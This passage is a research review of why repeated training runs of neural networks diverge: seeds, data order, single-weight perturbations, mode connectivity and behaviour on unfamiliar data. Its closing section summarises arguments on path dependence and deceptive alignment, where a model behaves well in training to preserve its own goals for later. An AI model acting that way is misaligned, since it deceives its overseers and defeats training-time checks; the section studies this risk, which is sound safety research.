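Two groups could also appear because runs learn a skill at random times. If every run will eventually learn the skill, stopping them all at the same step separates those that already have it from those that don't yet, so the groups are stages of training rather than end states. This could explain the Qwen results, where the failed runs might have learned the answer format with more training. It fits the question-forming models less well, because a score of 0% there means that the model consistently uses the simpler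 rule.

Sometimes even the ordinary loss separates the runs. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight seeds of a language model trained on web text in very small batches of 16. Five runs finished with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The three worse runs are so far apart that they look more like separate failures than a second group.

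Larger pretraining runs mostly come in small sets, and their results depend on the measure:

- In *ReScraper* (2026), five models with 400 million parameters had an average benchmark score of 0.154, with a standard deviation of 0.004.
- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of benchmarks. Their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points.
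- In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight models with 1.3 billion parameters differed greatly on several benchmarks, even when they saw the data in the same order. Their perplexity was relatively stable.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly became more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. As in the golden path study, an average distance cannot show whether runs form groups, but the result suggests that experiments on small models may overstate how much seeds matter in larger ones.

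### How many runs it takes

Most studies of large models have too few runs to show whether the results fall into separate groups. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek using three seeds, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They suggest that about one run in three may fail, but the low score could also be a rare accident or an ordinary result from a single group whose scores vary widely.

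Two other small studies describe their results as bimodal. In *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), small models learned to imitate a larger one. Under one training recipe, five seeds scored 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%, and the paper counts the two below 55% as collapsed. These scores are spread so evenly that the two groups depend on the choice of cutoff. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) has a clearer split. Six of eight runs learned to solve the harder types of equation, and the other two stalled, solving mostly the easiest type.

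The table gives the true failure rates that are compatible with each count, using exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Failed runs | Compatible failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| *Below the Noise Floor* | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* | 2 of 8 | 3% to 65% |
| *Through the Looking Glass* | 3 of 8 | 9% to 76% |
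| van der Wal and colleagues, largest size | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |

Small studies can also miss a rare outcome. If a fraction p of runs produce it, the chance that none of n independent runs does is (1 − p)^n. For an outcome that occurs in one run out of ten, a study of three runs has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of missing it.

| Number of runs | Chance of missing a 1-in-3 outcome | Chance of missing a 1-in-10 outcome | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 outcome |
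|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 2% | 35% | 90% |
| 25 | under 0.01% | 7% | 78% |
| 80 | practically zero | 0.02% | 45% |

Seeing a 1-in-10 outcome at least once with 95% probability takes 29 training runs, because the chance of missing it in all n runs is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. A 1-in-100 outcome takes 299 runs.

One unusual run does not establish a second group, since it could be a one-off accident like a loss spike. Five runs with the 1-in-10 outcome would give some idea of whether those runs resemble one another, but it takes 89 runs to have a 95% chance of getting at least five. Zhao and colleagues had 80 or more runs in most of their experiments, so their evidence for groups is much stronger than anyone else's.

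Few groups can afford to train a large model many times. In the multi-seed collections that van der Wal and colleagues list, the largest models have 7 billion parameters and were trained with ten seeds, on 210 billion tokens each. Even if all ten runs had turned out alike, they could have missed a less common outcome, because an outcome that occurs in one run out of ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in any of ten runs.

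## What separates the runs: initial weights, data order or small perturbations

Two runs of the same training recipe can differ in their initial weights, data order and hardware rounding. If the initial weights alone determine where a run ends, a deterministic equation started from the right weights might predict the result. If the result depends on data order or rounding, an equation that leaves them out can't predict where a particular run ends.

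### Changing one source at a time

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, varying one source of randomness at a time and fixing the others. They trained 100 networks for each source, then measured the spread in test accuracy and how often two networks gave different answers for the same test image.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Disagreement between two networks |
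|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Image augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Each source alone produced almost as much variation as all four together. If their effects were independent and additive, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.47 points instead of 0.26. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a share of the variation in this experiment to the initial weights.

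Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated the test with 4,000 runs per condition and found that the result depends on how long training lasts. After four epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when everything varied. After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160, a difference too small to detect even with 4,000 runs per condition.

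Other kinds of model show a similar overlap:

- For the image generators in *The FID Lottery*, varying only the training noise reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation, varying only the initial weights 67%, and varying only the data order 51%. The three variances add up to 29% more than the variance with everything random.
- Kim and colleagues trained language models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. With five models per condition, each figure is uncertain by roughly a third.
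- *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked how much different kinds of text contributed to learning at each stage, in language models with 160 million parameters. The broad pattern survived a change in either source, though data order may have mattered somewhat more.

The last comparison may overstate the effect of data order. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that the software for this family of models shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new data seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order.

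These measurements mostly concern performance on familiar data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models with three data orders and five sets of initial weights, then tested them on inputs unlike the training data. Neither data order nor initial weights affected accuracy on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, their effects were similar in size, and changing only one of them could move accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. Data order can therefore matter a great deal in this kind of test, which is also where runs fell into separate groups in the previous section.

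Failed runs make it harder to tell how much of the variation comes from initial weights and how much from data order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) fine-tuned BERT with every combination of a set of data orders and a set of initial weights for the new output layer. On three of the four tasks, some runs diverged and did little better than always guessing the most common answer. If a few failures account for much of the variance, the share credited to each source depends heavily on which combinations happened to fail.

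Jordan lists earlier studies that reached conflicting conclusions. Fort and colleagues found in 2019 that, when the learning rate was below its best value, data order affected predictions less than initial weights did. Bouthillier and colleagues reported in 2021 that data order had the larger effect. Differences in training length and learning rate could explain some of the disagreement.

### Changing a single weight

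To find out why every source had the same effect, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce it. They picked one weight in the first layer at random and changed it by a single bit, the smallest step 32-bit arithmetic allows. In one example, this changed the weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. Both networks finished at about 90% accuracy. Across 100 such runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points and two networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, almost the same as in the table above.

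Jordan got a similar result by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs of training, the changed and unchanged networks gave different predictions on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. The change had less effect in short training runs, where predictions differed on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds.

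The source of randomness hardly matters once training is long enough, because training amplifies any difference in the weights, however small, until the networks differ about as much as two unrelated runs.

The amplification needs a hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen made the one-bit change in linear models, no test prediction changed, as one would expect with a convex loss. Adding one fully connected hidden layer produced a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

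### Forking a run partway through

These experiments show that runs separate but not when. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a way to find out. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and augmentations. Then they compared the final weights W₁ and W₂ by measuring the error of networks on the straight line between them:

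αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1.

The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its two ends. If there is almost no barrier, the two networks are linearly mode connected, and Frankle and colleagues count them as having reached the same minimum. In the two-valley example, runs that end at −1 and +1 have a barrier of 1/4 in the loss, and runs that both end at +1 have none.

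A barrier on the straight line does not prove that the networks lie in fully separate valleys, because a curved path around it may have no rise in loss. Earlier work had found such paths between networks trained from different initial weights.

Frankle and colleagues allowed error to rise by up to two percentage points, and averaged over three sets of initial weights with three comparisons each.

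| Network and data | When copies stopped separating, by test error |
|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | already at the start |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) |

When Frankle and colleagues copied the larger networks at the start of training, error midway along the straight line between the trained copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. This rise disappeared when they copied the networks later in training. It still disappeared when they restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying and gave every copy a full-length run, so the later copies' shorter time to move apart does not explain its disappearance.

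For ResNet-20, the linearly connected region a run reaches depends on both the initial weights and the batches of the first 2,000 steps. After that, the current weights determine the region, whatever batches follow. A deterministic equation started at step 2,000 therefore has a much better chance of predicting the region than one started at step zero.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-20 and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and the barrier was again smaller when the copies split later. It also measured the curvature of the loss along the lines between copies. If the curvature is higher in the middle of a line, noise can push the weights back towards the flatter ends even when the loss is level. These "entropic barriers" became more important late in training, so it may be hard for SGD to move between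 two networks even when the loss doesn't rise along the line between them.

Networks that reach the same linearly connected region can still differ. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for 50 of 500 epochs, then let the randomness differ. The final spread in accuracy was nearly as large as when the randomness differed from the start, and the spread declined only gradually as they delayed the split further. Frankle and colleagues did not test this network, but 50 epochs is 10% of training, and a similar ResNet had settled on a region well before that point.

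### The Butterfly Effect

In the forking experiment, the copies receive different batches until training ends, so the experiment cannot show whether they separate because of continued noise or because training amplifies a small early difference. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the continued noise. They copied a network at time t, changed the weights of one copy slightly, and trained both on identical batches with identical augmentation and deterministic arithmetic. Without the weight change, the two copies finished exactly the same.

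They tried two kinds of perturbation and measured the size of each relative to the network's initial weights. A "batch" perturbation points along the gradient of a randomly drawn batch, like an extra training step, while a Gaussian perturbation points in a random direction.

For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a batch perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier at the end. Kwok and colleagues then applied changes of this scale to fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight still produced a barrier. That change is well below the hardware's ordinary rounding noise.

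The same perturbations had much less effect when applied just 0.5% of the way through training, at step 125 of 25,000. The learning rate was still warming up and had reached a quarter of its peak. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial weights produced any barrier.

The direction of the perturbation mattered less at the start of training than later. Networks were somewhat less sensitive to random directions than to batch directions, but both gave high barriers at initialization. This suggests that the early sensitivity comes from the state of the network rather than from minibatch noise in particular.

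Kwok and colleagues compared the final networks in four ways:

- **Distance between the weights.** In the ResNets trained from scratch, networks further apart had higher barriers. The distance did not grow exponentially over training, as a simple linear theory of chaos would predict.
- **The loss barrier on the straight line.** This also failed to grow exponentially, and its growth hardly depended on the size of the first perturbation.
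- **The barrier after matching neurons.** Since the order of the neurons does not affect the function, an algorithm reordered one network to resemble the other. This did not lower the barriers.
- **The similarity of internal activity.** Angular CKA, a measure of how differently two networks represent the same inputs, was larger after earlier and bigger perturbations, and generally rose with the barrier.

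The last two measures suggest that the networks compute different functions, but this evidence is not conclusive because a better matching algorithm might find an ordering that removes the barrier. Average test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% under every training setting, so the differences in function did not show up in overall performance.

A longer warm-up made training more stable, and so did a wider, shallower network, which Kwok and colleagues suggest is closer to the infinite-width kernel limit. Combining the two lowered the barriers further but did not remove them for changes made at initialization. The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix describe opposite effects.

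### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

Pretrained networks were far less sensitive to perturbations. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, perturbations of up to 1% left no measurable barrier, though perturbations of 10% could still produce one.

A tiny perturbation still changed the final weights. The weights of the two fine-tuned networks ended 39.4 apart after an early perturbation of 0.001%, and 40.4 apart after one a thousand times larger. Both networks nevertheless stayed in the same low-loss region.

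More pretraining did not always lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of five language tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Among four pretrained vision transformers, the one with an extra round of training on ImageNet had the largest barriers. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining can make a model brittle, but did not test that explanation. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs.

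In the BERT models, unlike in the image classifiers trained from scratch, the distance between weights was also a poor predictor of the barrier. So in larger models, weight distance is not a safe substitute for the other measures.

### What sensitivity means for predicting a single run

The single-weight experiments make it less useful to ask whether initial weights or data order separates the runs. Once the batches and arithmetic are fixed, the initial weights determine the whole run, but a prediction that starts from slightly rounded weights can end in the wrong region.

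Sensitivity to small perturbations also limits deterministic equations, because they introduce errors even when they start from exactly the right weights. In the one-weight example from the first section, gradient flow was off by about 5% after ten steps. That error later fades because the loss has one valley. In a deep network near initialization, a perturbation of 0.01% was enough to change where the run ended. Gradient flow is therefore unlikely to predict which region a particular ordinary run reaches, but it may still predict the loss or the average behaviour of many runs, since these barely change when a run lands in a different region.

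Lowering the learning rate might make runs more predictable but also slow training. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) measured the local Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which very close training paths separate. A positive exponent means that small differences grow exponentially at first. The share of starting points with a positive exponent approached 100% at about the learning rate where networks needed the fewest epochs to reach 90% validation accuracy. This result is compatible with the slower growth that Kwok and colleagues saw over whole runs, because exponential growth can last only while the paths are close together.

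*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) describes a two-layer network, trained on eight random data points, for which measuring the starting weights more precisely would hardly help predict the outcome. Because of a symmetry in the network, training cannot leave certain subspaces of the weights once it enters them, much like the traps that Chen and colleagues described. Training can end up in one such subspace, where the weights move chaotically forever, or in another end state elsewhere.

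The paper shows that this network can meet the conditions under which the starting points that lead to the chaotic state form a "riddled" set, meaning that arbitrarily close to each of them are other points that lead somewhere else. Knowing the starting point ten times more precisely makes the uncertain region ten times smaller when the boundary between two outcomes is smooth, but may hardly shrink it when the set is riddled.

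Gradient flow cannot show this behaviour, because its loss falls whenever the weights are moving, which rules out endless chaotic motion. The chaos comes from taking finite steps and does not require minibatch noise. The model is tiny, however, so the result does not establish that the basins of practical networks are riddled.

### Memory of the initial weight scale

Training can reduce the effect of differences in the overall size of the initial weights, even though it magnified differences in the starting point in the sensitivity experiments. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the initial weights multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They averaged test accuracy over ten seeds at each scale and used the gap between the highest and lowest averages as a measure of the network's "memory" of its initialization.

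With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the gap.

Under the same schedule, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay) and 4.0 for Muon. But 0.001 is an unusually low learning rate for SGD. With a well-tuned recipe (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmented images), SGD had no gap and reached 94.2% accuracy, so memory depends on the whole recipe and not just the optimizer.

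Das and colleagues explain these differences with a two-weight network like the one in the copying task, where gradient flow conserves a² − b² and so keeps a trace of the starting weights a and b. Three features of practical training can erase it, each at its own speed. Das and colleagues measure each one with a clock that adds up its effect over all the steps:

| Cause of forgetting | Clock | Why |
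|---|---|---|
| Finite steps with minibatch noise | (1/B) Σ η² | the shrinkage per step is proportional to η², and the part due to noise is proportional to 1/B |
| Weight decay of strength λ | λ Σ η | each step shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ |
| Adaptive optimizers such as Adam | Σ η | rescaling each weight's gradient separately breaks the conservation law |

The last entry is easiest to see in a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by η, whatever the size of its gradient. If a and b are both positive and both rise by η, then a² − b² changes by 2η(a − b). This change is proportional to η, while the change under SGD is proportional to η². At a learning rate of 0.001, η is 1,000 times as large as η².

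The first clock orders the results for plain SGD quite well. The clock values below ignore the gradual decay of the learning rate.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | SGD clock | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
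| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | about 470 | 4.5 |

The 5,000-epoch run still depended on its initial weights because the squared learning rate multiplied by training time remained small. Raising the learning rate tenfold increases this product a hundredfold, while training ten times longer increases it only tenfold.

Weight decay had a similar threshold. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a decay strength that brought the second clock to 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points. Five times as much decay raised the clock to 4.7 and reduced the gap to less than one point.

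The clocks are only approximate for real networks, since the derivations cover only small linear models. All of the experiments used ResNets on CIFAR-10. The problem also changed in much deeper ResNets, where large initial weights increasingly prevented the networks from fitting the training data at all.

These experiments vary the scale of the starting weights rather than the seed, and they average over ten seeds, which removes most of the variation between individual runs. They therefore show that noise and regularization can make outcomes more alike in one respect, but not that all runs reach the same network. Summers and Dinneen used a recipe much like the well-tuned one, with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmented images, and a one-bit change still altered a tenth of the predictions.

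Gradient flow is therefore likely to be most informative for recipes with low learning rates, large batches and no weight decay, where the initial weights keep their influence. For a well-tuned recipe, it can predict a difference between runs that does not occur, because it preserves an effect of the initial weights' scale that real training erases.

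## Which differences between trained networks count as different outcomes

Two training runs that use the same recipe can end with very different weights but almost the same loss. Whether these count as different outcomes depends on what a theory of training is supposed to predict, and researchers disagree about deterministic equations partly because they want to predict different things. The usual targets are the network's weights, its loss, its predictions on familiar data, its behaviour on unfamiliar data, and the internal mechanism behind its predictions.

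### Weights

Weights alone are too strict a standard, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Take a network with two hidden neurons and the output

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(b₁x) + a₂ ReLU(b₂x),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

| Network | b₁ | a₁ | b₂ | a₂ | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
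| B (A with its neurons swapped) | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Halfway between A and B | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C (A with its first neuron rescaled) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Networks A and B contain the same two neurons in a different order, so they give the same output for every input. Yet their weights are √10 ≈ 3.2 apart, and the network halfway between them outputs zero everywhere. Under the barrier test from the previous section, they would therefore count as separate minima. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, never changes a network's output, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of n neurons has n! equivalent orders, and for 512 neurons that number has 1,167 digits.

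Before comparing two networks, researchers can try to undo the symmetry by pairing each neuron in one with the most similar neuron in the other and putting them in the same order. For A and B, this removes the distance and the barrier. It does not help with A and C, which differ in how they divide a neuron's strength between its incoming and outgoing weights. It also would not help in the copying task, where different rotations of a layer give the same function. Matching preserves any real difference between the functions, which is what researchers want to measure.

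Nobody can check every possible ordering of a large network's neurons, so a barrier that remains after matching might only mean that the algorithm missed a better ordering. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) note in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that earlier work suggested networks that look disconnected may generally be connected after reordering. But in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, matching did not lower the barriers.

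Some differences in weights record how training went. Suppose a model takes one small step on data source A and one on source B. Let g_A and g_B be the two gradients and H_A and H_B the matrices of second derivatives, all at the starting point. The weights after A-then-B, minus the weights after B-then-A, are approximately

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

For instance, let the loss on A be (θ − 1)²/2 and the loss on B be 3(θ + 1)²/2, with θ starting at 0 and η = 0.1. Training on A first gives θ = −0.23, and training on B first gives θ = −0.17. The formula gives the difference of −0.06 exactly.

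Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, looked for this trace in pairs of language models trained on the same two sources in opposite orders. Across four language models, the direction given by the formula was enough to tell which model was trained in which order in 92% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. The trace faded with further training.

### Loss

Loss varies less between training runs than other outcomes do, and it barely differed between seeds in the language models Kim and colleagues trained. But predictions from different runs can become less alike even as every run's loss improves.

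This happened during the sharp divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found between seeds. They measured the difference between two models' next-token probabilities, p and q, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/q_i),

which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The models agreed closely at step 256, when they had learned little more than how common each token is. They diverged between then and step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though the loss kept falling. A theory that predicted the loss curve perfectly would give no hint of this.

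At the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", and less well on nouns, verbs and rare words. They disagreed more on rare words than they had before training. Untrained models agree only because none of them has learned anything, so this increase is less alarming than it sounds.

### Predictions on familiar data

Image classifiers trained from different seeds differ in test accuracy, but a test set is only a sample of the images a classifier might be given. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, first circulated as *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan studied how much of the difference would remain on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time. The highest and lowest test accuracies differed by 1.4 percentage points.

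Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage was mostly specific to the images on which they had scored well.

This happens because errors on different images are almost independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events were independent, 22.0% of runs would classify both correctly. In practice, 21.8% of runs classified both correctly.

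Let ε_i be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n the number of test images. Independent errors would give test accuracy a variance of

(1/n²) Σ_i ε_i(1 − ε_i).

That predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The excess variance is an estimate of how much true accuracy varies between runs. These rounded figures give a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points for true accuracy, and Jordan reports 0.033. The table makes the same comparison for other cases, using standard deviations in percentage points.

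| Training | Spread on the test set | Estimated spread in true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, same task | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The seed hardly affects true accuracy in ordinary image training that runs to convergence. It has a larger effect when training is very short and in BERT-large fine-tuning, which is known to be unstable.

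If a training recipe is calibrated, its accuracy on a finite test set must vary somewhat between runs. Calibrated means that among the images that a fraction q of runs label as cats, about a fraction q are cats. With two classes, a run gets such an image wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), while the variance of its answer is q(1 − q), half as much. The variance of test accuracy is therefore about half the error rate divided by the number of test images, as long as true accuracy barely varies between runs. An error rate of 5% on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Across 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, this formula predicted the measured spread very accurately.

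Jordan's data also suggest that, on familiar images, this recipe produces a single group of runs. Out of about 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by 2 percentage points or more. If there were two equally common groups of runs whose error rates differed by 30 points on certain images, any two of those images would depart from independence by 0.3²/4, or 2.25 points. Four such images would produce six pairs, more than the five observed. Groups with smaller differences could go undetected.

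The runs still compute different functions. Even if overall accuracy is stable, someone who depends on the answer for one particular image, such as the one that 36% of runs get right, cannot know in advance what a new run will predict.

### Behaviour on unfamiliar data

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On sentences similar to the training data, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of examples.

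They then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2% across models, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on the whole category of sentences with misleading shared words ranged from 5% to 55%. Results in the other five categories were reasonably consistent, so most of the variation concerned a single shortcut.

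Juneja and colleagues used the same models to test whether these differences correspond to separate regions of the loss surface. For each pair, they measured the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any part of the straight line between the two models, using only the loss on familiar data. The models formed two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and high ones between them. Models in the smaller cluster mostly treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while those in the larger one were sensitive to syntax but relied on syntactic shortcuts. All the models started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons probably kept the same order, and permutation symmetry is unlikely to explain the barriers.

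*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) says that splitting the 100 models by their accuracy on misleading sentences is essentially equivalent to splitting them by connectivity. Juneja and colleagues' results are less clear-cut. Models near the edge of one cluster behave somewhat like models in the other, and cluster membership explains only part of the long tail of scores.

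They also found clusters among models fine-tuned to recognize duplicate questions, and followed them during training. Some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those deep inside a cluster became more firmly settled in it. This pattern is better evidence for separate end states than a single set of final scores, because it reduces the chance that the weaker models were just learning more slowly.

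Image classifiers also vary more on unfamiliar data, but the increase is much smaller than for BERT. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classifiers that Jordan trained, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 percentage points on a set of sketches. The increase was probably larger for BERT because McCoy and colleagues tested which of two rules it had learned from training data that hardly distinguished them, whereas sketches are just harder to recognize.

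Deliberately changing the order of the data can similarly affect a few abilities and leave most others unchanged. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), language models trained first on texts with more varied verbs were about 9 points more accurate on one type of "wh" question, averaged over sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The gain was largest in models of up to 70 million parameters and absent at 410 million.

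### Internal mechanism

Networks can also reach the same answers by different methods. The standard example is modular addition, such as 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods that small networks learn.

In the clock method, the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. To add two angles α and β, the network has to multiply their coordinates, as in

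cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The pizza method avoids most of this multiplication by averaging the two points on the circle instead. Their midpoint is

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).

The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 in the direction of 30°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as do those of all other pairs that add up to 2 modulo 12. The network can therefore read the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other, like 3 and 9, because their midpoint is at the centre. A network can get around this by using several circles with the numbers spaced differently on each.

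The learned method switched sharply between clock and pizza as the network's width and attention strength changed. Many networks contained several imperfect copies of the pizza method. Because these experiments varied the network's design, they show that small design changes can alter the mechanism, but not how often changing only the seed does so.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these two algorithms are approximate versions of the same calculation, which is based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a whole number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, for example, one can add their remainders. Those of 8 are 2 and 0, and those of 6 are 0 and 2, so the sums are 2 and 2. The only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2.

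A prime modulus such as 59 has no exact remainders of this kind. But groups of neurons in a pizza network respond to numbers spaced about 4 apart, which gives an approximate remainder. The same pattern appears in a clock network, so whether the two networks count as different outcomes depends on how detailed the description is.

A similar distinction arises between networks that learn steadily and those that "grok", meaning they start to do well on new data only long after fitting the training data. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract, compares the two on three tasks, including modular addition, and reports that they learn the same features but encode them differently.

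In language models, broad internal structure seems to vary little between seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares small models from four seeds using maps of how their attention heads respond to individual tokens, and the large-scale patterns in the maps are very similar. The paper examines only one seed closely, so smaller differences remain unexplained.

### Path dependence and unintended goals

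Behaviour on unfamiliar data and internal mechanism are especially important in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a model could behave well throughout training and still have acquired a different goal. Hebbar and Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training. When path dependence is extremely high, runs learn different features early on, and these persist and shape the final model. When it is extremely low, all runs arrive at much the same model, and late training often replaces what was learned earlier.

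They give several reasons to expect high dependence. A network may have several stable ways to represent the same task. A feature that a model learns early may remove the error that would have led it to learn a rival feature. Some complex features have several parts that are useless on their own, so training may find these features only by certain routes.

On the other hand, a late transition such as grokking might erase early features. There may be only one good way to represent a task, so every run reaches it. High-dimensional loss surfaces may also contain many low-loss paths between solutions that look very different. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which case applies.

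If dependence is high, a test halfway through training can reveal a lot about the final model, and an early correction is likely to last. But two laboratories with slightly different training recipes might get models with different goals. If dependence is low, results should carry over better between laboratories, but a reassuring test result from halfway through training may no longer hold at the end.

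Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* develops the argument. A deceptively aligned model performs well in training only because doing so helps it keep its own goals and pursue them later. During training it behaves exactly like a model with the intended goals, so which of the two emerges depends on the implicit bias of training.

With high path dependence, the outcome depends on what the model learns first. Hubinger expects a model to understand its training process before its goals are fully correct, because rough goals are enough for most early tasks. Making those goals long-term would then be a small change that immediately improves performance, since a model with long-term goals has a reason to do whatever training rewards.

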